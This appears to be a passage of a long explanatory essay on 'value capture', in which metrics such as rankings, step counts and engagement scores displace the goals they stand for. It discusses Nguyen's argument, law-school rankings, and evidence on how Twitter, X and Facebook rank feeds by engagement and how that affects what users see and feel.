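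Capture can also go deeper in some people than in others. In wholesale capture, a person's account of what she values changes, as when a lecturer who once wanted to find things out now says she wants to publish in famous journals. In application capture, the lecturer still sincerely says she cares about truth, but she judges her year by counting her papers and plans the next year by the same standard. Nguyen suspects that application capture is just as common. It is also harder to detect, because a survey of her values would show no change.

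A metric is attractive partly because it is easy to understand. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to process, even if the only difference is a clearer typeface. People can also use a number to settle arguments, since a lecturer who says she published four papers needn't explain why any of them mattered. Nguyen compares the relief this brings to the pleasure of a game, in which players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing.

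In his book *The Score*, published in January 2026, he asks why scoring systems bring so much joy in games but "drain the life out of everything" in rankings and bureaucracies, according to a university announcement, One-U Responsible AI Initiative's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026). His earlier paper suggests part of the answer is that a game offers only a brief escape from complicated values. A chess player stops wanting to take her opponent's king when the game ends after an hour, while a lecturer lives with her publication count for a whole career. The book also considers how institutions limit the data they collect, and the announcement applies this to AI. If a program learns to predict student success from graduation rates, it will miss any growth in curiosity or creativity because nobody recorded it.

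### The case for values that fit

Nguyen's main argument against value capture rests on how well a goal fits the person pursuing it. People usually learn what to care about in their work or hobbies by trying a goal for a while and noticing how their lives go, rather than by reasoning from first principles. Nguyen takes this idea from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. Interest and satisfaction suggest that the goal suits them, and they adjust it if they feel boredom or dread. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of getting up harder and harder routes, and it made him miserable. He then began to look for elegant routes that he could climb with control, and his trips left him happy and rested.

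An institution can't allow its metric to vary in this way. Porter cites the hide, an old English measure of land equal to whatever would support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, so it was a good measure of what land was worth to the people on it. But only they could say how large a hide was, and a distant official needs acres, which are the same everywhere. For the same reason, a university needs a publication count that every department calculates the same way. The count would lose its purpose if each lecturer adjusted it to fit her own idea of good work.

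Uniformity makes a metric useful to a large organization, but it also makes the metric a poor personal goal. Someone who adopts the metric as her own value gets one that fits the institution's needs and gives up the chance to adjust it to her own. The problem is therefore not limited to badly chosen metrics.

A more serious objection is that many people choose to be captured. They buy a Fitbit because they expect the numbers to motivate them. Nguyen agrees that the choice can be free and informed, but he thinks the value they adopt may still suit them badly. He compares the choice to accepting a phone's licence agreement, which the buyer can only take or leave as a whole.

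Such devices also help people with weak willpower. Nguyen accepts this, and says that capture may sometimes be worth its drawbacks. Controlled use, which is meant to avoid those drawbacks, may not help as much. A step count may get a tired person off the sofa precisely because she has stopped asking what steps are for. Someone who reconsiders the target every evening will often find a reason to stay in. Reviewing it every few months, as the man who wanted to feel better in his body does, seems a sensible compromise, though he has to remember to do it. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten that larger goal.

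The objection that all values come from society shaped Nguyen's argument the most. An earlier version of his paper claimed that capture violates autonomy. He gave up that claim because he couldn't reconcile it with feminist work on how much even independent people get their values from others. He now says there is nothing wrong with getting a value from outside, as long as one then adapts it. His example is a friend who taught him to love jazz and would have been disappointed if his taste had still matched hers exactly ten years later.

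This is a good reply, but it assumes that people left to themselves will do the adapting. Nguyen avoided most exercise for his first twenty years because he thought it meant burning calories on a treadmill. His own idea of exercise was as crude as any metric, and a step count might have done him more good than no goal at all. The tailoring argument is strongest for people who already understand well what an activity offers, such as experienced teachers or climbers, and much weaker for beginners.

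The argument is also weaker where people need to act together. Nguyen describes a slightly fictionalized campaign by the humanities departments at his university, which agreed to press for 5 percent more posts and a 20 percent increase in representation of people of color. He would have liked to include creative work, but they had no measure of it that successive representatives could track for years. The members chose these targets themselves, but the targets still left out what was hard to count. Nguyen thinks this loss is acceptable for goals such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He sees much less reason for everyone to share one definition of fitness or good music.

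In related work, Nguyen argues that capture can be hard to escape because what people value directs their attention. A runner who cares only about her weekly distance may never notice the pleasures that would have given her a better goal. White points out that this claim needs evidence, and cites laboratory experiments in which people learned to associate a colour with a money reward. In later tasks where the colour was irrelevant, it still slowed them down. The experiments make the mechanism somewhat more plausible, but being distracted by a colour is very different from giving up an ambition. White also concedes that the set-up is very unlike life online.

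### Changed wants or changed incentives?

People can pursue a score without coming to want it for its own sake. A dean who thinks a ranking is nonsense will still try to raise the school's position if donations depend on it. It would be better evidence of wanting the score itself if people pursued it without any reward, or still behaved differently after the reward ended.

Nguyen's main evidence is research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*'s rankings of American law schools. The University of Iowa's Obermann Center (2013) reported that they had been collecting data since 2003 and had interviewed about 170 people involved in legal education. According to Inside Higher Ed, one of their papers drew on interviews with deans and other administrators at 75 law schools, conversations with dozens of prospective students, and 15 years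 of admissions data. Some of the deans spoke anonymously, which probably made them franker. Espeland and Sauder also studied online discussions among applicants and published their full account as *Engines of Anxiety* in 2016.

They found that before the rankings, law schools had pursued different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or service to a poor local community. Applicants read about these missions, visited schools and asked themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings existed, a school that spent its effort on something the formula ignored, such as serving a poor community, fell in the rankings and then lost applicants and donations. According to Nguyen, they concluded that most schools gave up their original missions and reorganized admissions and teaching around the formula, which gave the most weight to new students' grades and test scores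 and to graduates' employment.

Incentives are enough to explain this in the administrators' case. The magazine began ranking law schools in the 1980s, but Sauder told the Obermann Center that schools didn't take the rankings seriously until the mid-1990s. We would expect this delay if deans were responding to applicants and donors rather than to the appeal of the number itself. Nguyen says in his 2024 paper that the schools' behaviour can be understood as a case of perverse incentives. He had gone further in *Transparency is Surveillance*, where he cited Espeland and Sauder for the claim that administrators at first weighed the rankings against other values, but within a decade most seemed to have made rank their primary goal.

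At least some deans seem to have kept their own view. In November 2022 the law schools of Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data to the magazine, and dozens of others followed. But Yale had come first in every annual ranking and could leave at little risk, so its departure is weak evidence of what a dean whose school ranked eightieth thought.

Nguyen regards the students as the clear case of value capture. Some of them cared about rank because employers do, but he reports that most seemed to care about it directly and assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school, as defined by the list. He may be right, but online discussions are weak evidence, because an applicant who expects employers to look at rank has good reason to talk about it constantly. Sauder and Lancaster, in *Do Rankings Matter?*, treat the rankings as a signal of quality that influences both where students apply and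 whom schools admit. On that view, a student may follow the list because she can't inspect nearly two hundred schools, without the list having changed what she wants. It would be stronger evidence if students chose the higher-ranked of two schools when they knew that the difference in rank would affect neither their job prospects nor their education.

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry describes a case with weaker incentives. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, along with a long report explaining how much the ranking oversimplifies. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to improve their positions, although a higher rank brought no concrete reward. This is a better example of value capture than the law schools. But a minister may still have an incentive to seek a higher rank, because voters and foreign governments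 will notice it.

An experiment in Israel went further by removing the incentive. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Lateness at these centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level, while there was no such rise at the four centres without a fine. The six centres abolished the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed at the higher level until the study ended.

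Like a score, a fine puts a simple public number in place of something richer, in this case consideration for a teacher who wants to go home. Parents faced no formal penalty either before the fine began or after it ended, so the fine itself can't explain why they kept arriving late afterwards. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine may have taught parents to see the teacher's extra time as something they could buy, and that they kept this view when the price fell to zero. That would be a lasting change in their reasons, and perhaps in how much they wanted to be considerate. But the parents may instead have learned from the small fine that the centre wouldn't react severely to repeated lateness, which they hadn't known before. In that case, their wants need not have changed. The results fit both explanations, and the experiment tracked lateness for only four weeks after the fine ended.

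*The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), by the consumer researcher Jordan Etkin, comes closest to testing the effect of measurement by itself. In six experiments, Etkin had people do pleasant things such as colouring, walking and reading, and measured how much some of them did. In one experiment, about a hundred students coloured in shapes. Those who could see their running count coloured more shapes than the others but enjoyed it less. People who tracked their steps for a day also walked more but enjoyed walking less. Etkin found that counting drew attention to output and made the activity feel like work. It could also make people less likely to continue afterwards.

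Incentives can't easily explain these results, because the effect came from measurement, not from a prize for a high count. The results are the best evidence here that a number can change what people want, although the activities were brief and the changes may not have lasted. But they don't show what Nguyen calls value capture. His walker comes to want steps for their own sake, whereas Etkin's participants lost some of their desire for the activity, and nothing in the results suggests that they wanted a higher score afterwards. They did more colouring and walking but liked them less, so the counts alone would have given a false impression of how much they liked the activities.

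## How engagement came to stand for what users want

Social media companies want to know which posts a person would like to see, but they mostly have a record of what that person has clicked, liked, replied to, shared or kept watching. These recorded actions are called *engagement*. Using them to judge what people want carries the same risk as judging how much Etkin's students enjoyed colouring by counting their shapes.

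A company that treats engagement as a guide to what people want is relying on *revealed preference*, which means judging wants by behaviour. The alternative is *stated preference*, what people say they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that economists have usually trusted behaviour more, because survey answers may not predict what people do and may reflect what they think the questioner hopes to hear. Companies also have a practical reason to rely on behaviour, since every visit produces engagement data while few users ever answer a question about a post. Engagement still decides most of what people see, but some platforms also use surveys. Experts from seven large ones agreed at a workshop that many platforms train models to predict survey answers, and that using these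 predictions in the ranking can keep users coming back.

### Predict, multiply, add, sort

The earliest feeds listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The feeds that replaced them rank posts by predicted engagement, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). For each post that might appear, models trained on past behaviour estimate the chance that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

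The models learn the chances from data, but the company chooses the weights. Twitter published its weights in 2023, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* reproduce them. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75. Muting or blocking the author, or asking to see less, had a weight of −74, and a report had a weight of −369. Twitter revised the list soon after releasing it, which may be why early accounts differ. For example, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* quotes an analyst who put a reply at 27 reposts, but with these weights it equals 27 likes.

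Suppose a woman who cycles to work follows a neighbour who posts photographs of her garden. She also follows a columnist who has just posted that people who cycle to work are selfish. The table shows each post's score under the 2023 weights, using invented probabilities for her responses.

| Action | Weight | Chance, garden | Points, garden | Chance, column | Points, column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
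| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 3% | 0.030 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 5% | 0.675 |
| Mute, block or "show less" | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| Total | | | 0.228 | | 0.325 |

She is ten times as likely to like the garden, but the column ranks first, and nearly all of its positive score comes from a 5 percent chance that she will reply. The formula has no term for whether a reply is friendly. An additional 1 percent chance that the columnist would answer her would add 0.75 points, more than everything else in the column's total.

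The negative weight protects her somewhat. If the chance that she would hide the column rose from 0.5 percent to just over 0.63 percent, the garden would rank above it. Narayanan welcomed this part of the formula because it lets people improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they don't want.

The weights apply to predicted chances, not to replies already received, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the total, so the weights don't show that Twitter thought one reply was worth as much as 27 likes. X gave this explanation in the code it released in August 2026, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The release also included new weights, which keep a like at 0.5 but lower a reply to 5. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the agency Foreground Digital, lists the weight for "not interested" as −43.2.

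If the cyclist's chances stay the same and any negative reaction takes the form of "not interested", the garden now scores about 0.16 and the column about 0.05, which reverses their order. This simplifies the new system, which predicts about sixty actions, but the example shows that the ranking depends on how a company chooses to combine signals as well as on how users behave. Facebook had made a similar choice in 2018, when it gave more weight to comments.

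### Acting on a post and valuing it

If the cyclist enjoys a good argument, the 2023 ranking served her well. But she may instead reply, lose twenty minutes and wish she had never seen the column, and her reply would look the same in the data.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled such a user as two decision-makers, a reflective one and an impulsive one, which psychologists call *system 2* and *system 1*. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) builds on a simple version of the model, in which the reflective side decides whether to start and the impulsive side decides how long to continue. After each item, the impulsive side stops with some fixed probability. If that probability is one in five, she watches five items on average, and if it is one in twenty, she watches twenty. The probability depends on how hard the material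 is to put down, which may have little to do with how much she values it.

Suppose a user opens a video app in her lunch break and values the first five clips at 2 each. Each further clip is worth −1 to her, because she had meant to go for a walk. Five clips are then worth 10 to her in total, twelve are worth 3, and twenty are worth −5. If the app becomes harder to put down, her viewing rises while its value to her falls. Eventually, on reflection, she deletes the app, and her viewing drops to zero. Until then, a company that measures viewing could easily mistake a more compulsive product for a better one.

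*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) supports the distinction experimentally. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. So a company that asked users what they enjoyed, instead of counting clicks, might still misjudge what they ideally want.

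*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) looked for a similar gap in Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that a ratings company considers unreliable. Of the 38 people who passed the initial checks, 34 showed a gap. The researchers then interviewed only 20 of them, selected because they showed the gap, so the interviews can't establish how common such feelings are. The interviewees also tended to blame the ranking, which is weak evidence against it because blaming the ranking is more comfortable than blaming oneself.

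### What it costs to steer a feed

A user who understands all this could try to train the feed by ignoring whatever she doesn't want to see again. Shirali works out when this is worth her while. In his model the users move first and the platform responds, the reverse of the order in the Jury and Contestant model.

His example is someone who opens a music service at work and wants calm music. She also loves a singer whose songs keep her listening longer but distract her. Suppose a calm piece is worth 10 to her while she works and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. The service earns more when she listens longer, and enough other users want the singer that it plays the singer by default.

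If she accepts the singer's songs, she gets 8 every time, because the service keeps recommending them. If she skips the first one, she gets nothing this time, but the service can infer from the skip what kind of listener she is, and she gets 10 every time from then on. Let γ be how much she values the next recommendation relative to the present one. Accepting is worth 8 ÷ (1 − γ) in total, and skipping is worth 10γ ÷ (1 − γ), so skipping is better only if γ is more than 0.8.

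Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. The horizon must be longer than

r(b) ÷ (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value of what she really wants and r(a) the value of the tempting alternative. Here that is 10 ÷ 2, or 5. If her horizon is shorter, she does best by her own lights to go along with the singer, and the service in effect trains her.

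If the tempting item were worth only 2, the formula would require a horizon of just 1.25, so even a fairly impatient person would skip it. If it were worth 9.5, she would need a horizon of 20. People should therefore find it easier to rid a feed of rubbish than of gripping material that is nearly as good as what they want. They lose less on each gripping item they fail to skip, although small losses can add up over years of use.

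A button that takes a little effort to press can make this easier. Suppose we set that effort at 1, and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. She can then press the button each time the singer comes up and still listen about half the time, because the effort is enough to show that she means it. The horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. This supports Narayanan's view that the "show less" option is useful. But the model assumes that she knows exactly what each song is worth to her and that the service interprets everyone's behaviour correctly. Shirali has no data on real users, and Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted even when they had such controls.

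### Asking people about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues tested how far Twitter's ranking departed from what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online work. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed and covered the screen so that nobody could read them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all of these tweets in random order and said what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet left them feeling about each political side.

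A user's chronological feed reflects her own choice of whom to follow, so if the ranked feed is angrier, that choice alone can't explain the difference. She might still prefer the angriest tweets from those accounts but have no way to ask for them. The question about what she wanted to see tests whether she does prefer them.

The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 would move a typical tweet from the 50th to about the 68th percentile.

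| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52 percent and 38 percent in the chronological feed. After reading the political tweets in the ranked feed, people felt worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). Milli and colleagues had expected people to feel happier and calmer when reading the ranked feed, because platforms test their rankings partly by whether users return. Readers did feel happier (0.12), but they also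 felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Overall, users liked the tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological one, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. But the improvement was tiny, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. Engagement was a misleading guide for political tweets, because users said they were less keen to see the ones the algorithm had picked than the ones in the chronological feed.

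Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as the engagement-ranked feed did. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

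The engagement feed showed people more from their political opponents than the chronological feed did, 16 percent of political tweets against 11 percent. Users who thought about what they wanted chose to see less from their opponents. This complicates the idea that engagement appeals to people's worst impulses while surveys reveal their better judgement. Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be partly deliberate. In an earlier Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues, however, ranking by stated preference reduced people's bias towards their own racial and religious groups.

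The simulation had only about twenty tweets to draw on, half of them from the engagement algorithm. A platform could choose from thousands, perhaps including civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the simulated feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. This result is encouraging, but it is another calculation on the same small set of tweets, and no users tried the resulting feed.

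The main results cover only two weeks. They can't show how the feed affected people over months, or what it encouraged people to write. If users had already learned to write angry tweets because the algorithm promoted them, those tweets would appear in the chronological feed too, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's influence. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

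Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same data to find out which accounts benefited. To correct for the political imbalance, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. The *New York Times*, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none of them was in the top ten in the ranked feeds. Elon Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179.

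Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the ranking than others did. This advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for Musk's replies and reposts, account verification, and posting behaviour, including how agitating the posts were. They conclude that the algorithm probably rewarded behaviour more common among these accounts, rather than their politics. The analysis is correlational, but it gives authors who want a larger audience a plausible reason to write more agitating posts.

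### Stated values and replies

Asking people about each tweet shows what they want from a feed at that moment. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people care about in life. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, security and pleasure. A language model trained on human judgements then identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts participants followed. The researchers measured which of these posts the algorithm was more likely to promote to the "For You" feed.

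They compared each person's ranking of values with the ranking in the posts, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For posts from followed accounts the average was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that the algorithm amplified it was −0.15 (95 percent confidence interval −0.17 to −0.13), so the algorithm was somewhat more likely to promote posts that expressed values the user ranked low. Participants did not notice this. When asked which values they thought the feed amplified, they gave answers that agreed slightly with their own values.

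The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, security and following rules, and to demote posts about caring and concern for others, which helps explain the difference.

A correlation of −0.15 is clearly different from zero but weak. It also doesn't show that people disliked the posts. Someone who ranks security low and caring high may still want to read about a burglary in her street, but based on her questionnaire answers, that post would count as conflicting with her values. The figure doesn't cover posts from strangers, because the researchers examined only the accounts that people followed.

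Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what participants did over the following 24 hours. People tended to like and repost what agreed with their values. The correlations for likes were 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, and those for reposts were 0.41 and 0.28. For replies, the correlations were close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but the 2023 weights favoured them heavily over likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they object to, the algorithm learns that they reply to such posts, and it shows them more.

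Stanford's summary, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper doesn't support this. Likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, went mainly to posts that fitted people's values.

Even the more careful explanation rests on few observations. The researchers had 961 engagements with labelled posts, from 149 people. If 6.8 percent of those were replies, there were only about 65 replies, split between the parties. The researchers also did not vary the reply weight, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

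X may have run something close to that test. After the paper came out, Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote that the system's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports his claim that the company had given this prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts a month earlier, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. He gave no data and didn't explain how X measured ragebait. JOPR's reading of the code also suggests a smaller boost, in which the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, making the weight four times as large. Still, Bier had inside knowledge and no obvious reason to invent the problem, so his account makes the loop more believable.

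Some of the same researchers have also tested an alternative, feeds that rank posts by values the user chooses. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that these feeds differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds ranked by chosen values could themselves become echo chambers.

### Does the ranking change people?

A feed could show people posts they would rather not see without changing their politics. In 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues published the best-known test of whether a feed's ranking affects users' politics. Working with Meta during the 2020 American election, they replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content. But over up to three months, the researchers found no significant effect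 on political attitudes or on *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a related experiment in which researchers substantially reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources. People also saw fewer uncivil posts, but they didn't become less polarized.

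These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that switching off a ranked feed will quickly make its users less hostile. They are compatible with the findings of Milli and colleagues, who asked people how they felt immediately after reading each tweet, because those feelings may fade before the next survey. The experiments don't show what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed, because each participant's friends, and the newspapers and politicians they followed, were still writing for audiences with ranked feeds.

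They show even less about whether people wanted the posts they saw. Somebody can find a feed tiresome without becoming more partisan. The fall in time spent doesn't settle the question either, because the dispute is over whether time spent reflects what people want.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that switching a ranked feed on might have a larger effect than switching it off, which is what earlier researchers had tested. If a ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, they will still see posts from those accounts after the ranking is switched off. In the summer of 2023, the team randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the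 change in both directions.

Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7 percent compared with 8.0 percent). Among people who started with the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on political views. This group was about three times as large, so a smaller sample can't explain the difference.

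Neither change altered affective polarization or party loyalty, which agrees with the results from Meta. Neither had a significant effect on life satisfaction either, so the extra engagement brought no detectable improvement in people's lives, though seven weeks of a slightly different feed would be unlikely to change something so broad.

The ranked feed was the default, so people who had chosen the chronological feed were unusual, and a typical new user might react differently. The experiment also compared two complete feeds. X's ranking brought in posts from strangers and, as Narayanan points out, multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four. The political shift may have come from these features, or from who was posting on X at the time, rather than from the weights on likes and replies. The experiment ended more than two years before X introduced its new ranking system in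 January 2026.

To isolate the effect of hostile posts, researchers need to move those posts and leave the rest of the feed alone. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did this on X without the company's help, using a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this affected how people felt about the other political side, unlike switching the whole ranking on or off. Milli and colleagues report that people in the same study liked and shared posts as much as before when hostile posts moved down. At least by those measures, a platform could show less hostility without losing engagement.

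## What happened when platforms changed the measure

A platform that finds its measure misleading can choose another one. Facebook did this in 2018, when it began to award points for "meaningful social interactions". YouTube moved from counting clicks to counting viewing time, and later began asking viewers what they thought. Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed to American regulators and Congress in 2021. The account of YouTube's changes comes mainly from the company.

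### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and for years they had been writing fewer posts of their own, so staff feared that people would eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on the leaked documents by Hagey and Horwitz, says the teams that studied the decline never found its cause, though they suspected that professional video was part of the problem. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee blamed ranking itself, though other employees disagreed. The employee's argument was that good ranking hides the dull posts of distant acquaintances, so adding them as friends has little downside, and people then share less that is personal.

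In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive watching was worse for people's well-being than interacting with each other. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as more connection and less "consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site, and Fortune (2018) reported at the end of the month that changes to the feed had already cut that time by about 5 percent. Staff also had the less public aim of reversing the fall in comments and posts.

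Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, gives the points that Facebook settled on for the first half of 2018.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for event invitations.) A comment counted as significant, and earned 30 points, if it was at least about five words long. Facebook multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger earned 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value. Like Twitter's formula, Facebook's did not account for whether a comment was friendly.

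Facebook put this together in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that they cared more about who responded than about how. Many didn't much value having a post reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook also ran experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. So the weights partly reflected what would get people to post again, not only what they found meaningful. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the surveys apparently never asked about the content of posts or comments.

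### Complaints from publishers and parties

By Facebook's own measures, the change worked at first. It slowed the fall in comments and generally raised the number of daily users. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. In India, the new ranking reduced the number of daily users on Android phones, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in eleven countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that pursuing the points no longer increased visits.

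In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A post about things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled to find an audience.

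BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a reason to complain about the new ranking. But a Facebook researcher looked into it that November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a divisive subject may attract both, but a publisher who wants clicks can use the pattern without knowing its cause.

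Political parties had noticed the same thing. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to rely on such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the site.

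These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has a reason to blame someone else for it. Spain was also in the middle of a crisis over Catalan independence. Constella Intelligence, a security firm, found that the proportion of insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent in the fifteen months after the clashes of autumn 2017, but the crisis alone could explain that rise. The Polish estimate is stronger evidence because it is specific and because the team admitted to something unflattering.

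The leaked record is also incomplete. Cameron and colleagues published three notes from an internal series explaining the points and withheld two others because they considered them too sensitive. Facebook ran many controlled experiments, but outsiders know about them mostly from a sentence or two in a memo.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", many of which had been growing for decades. That is true, but Facebook's employees had made the narrower claim that the change rewarded angry posts. Another spokesperson told Metz that the company had based the points on a significant amount of research, had run three tests on some users before the launch, and had counted likes, comments and shares before 2018 too. Lars Backstrom, who ran engineering for the feed, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization,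 and that Facebook employed an "integrity team" to track down these exploits.

### Fixes that had to protect the score

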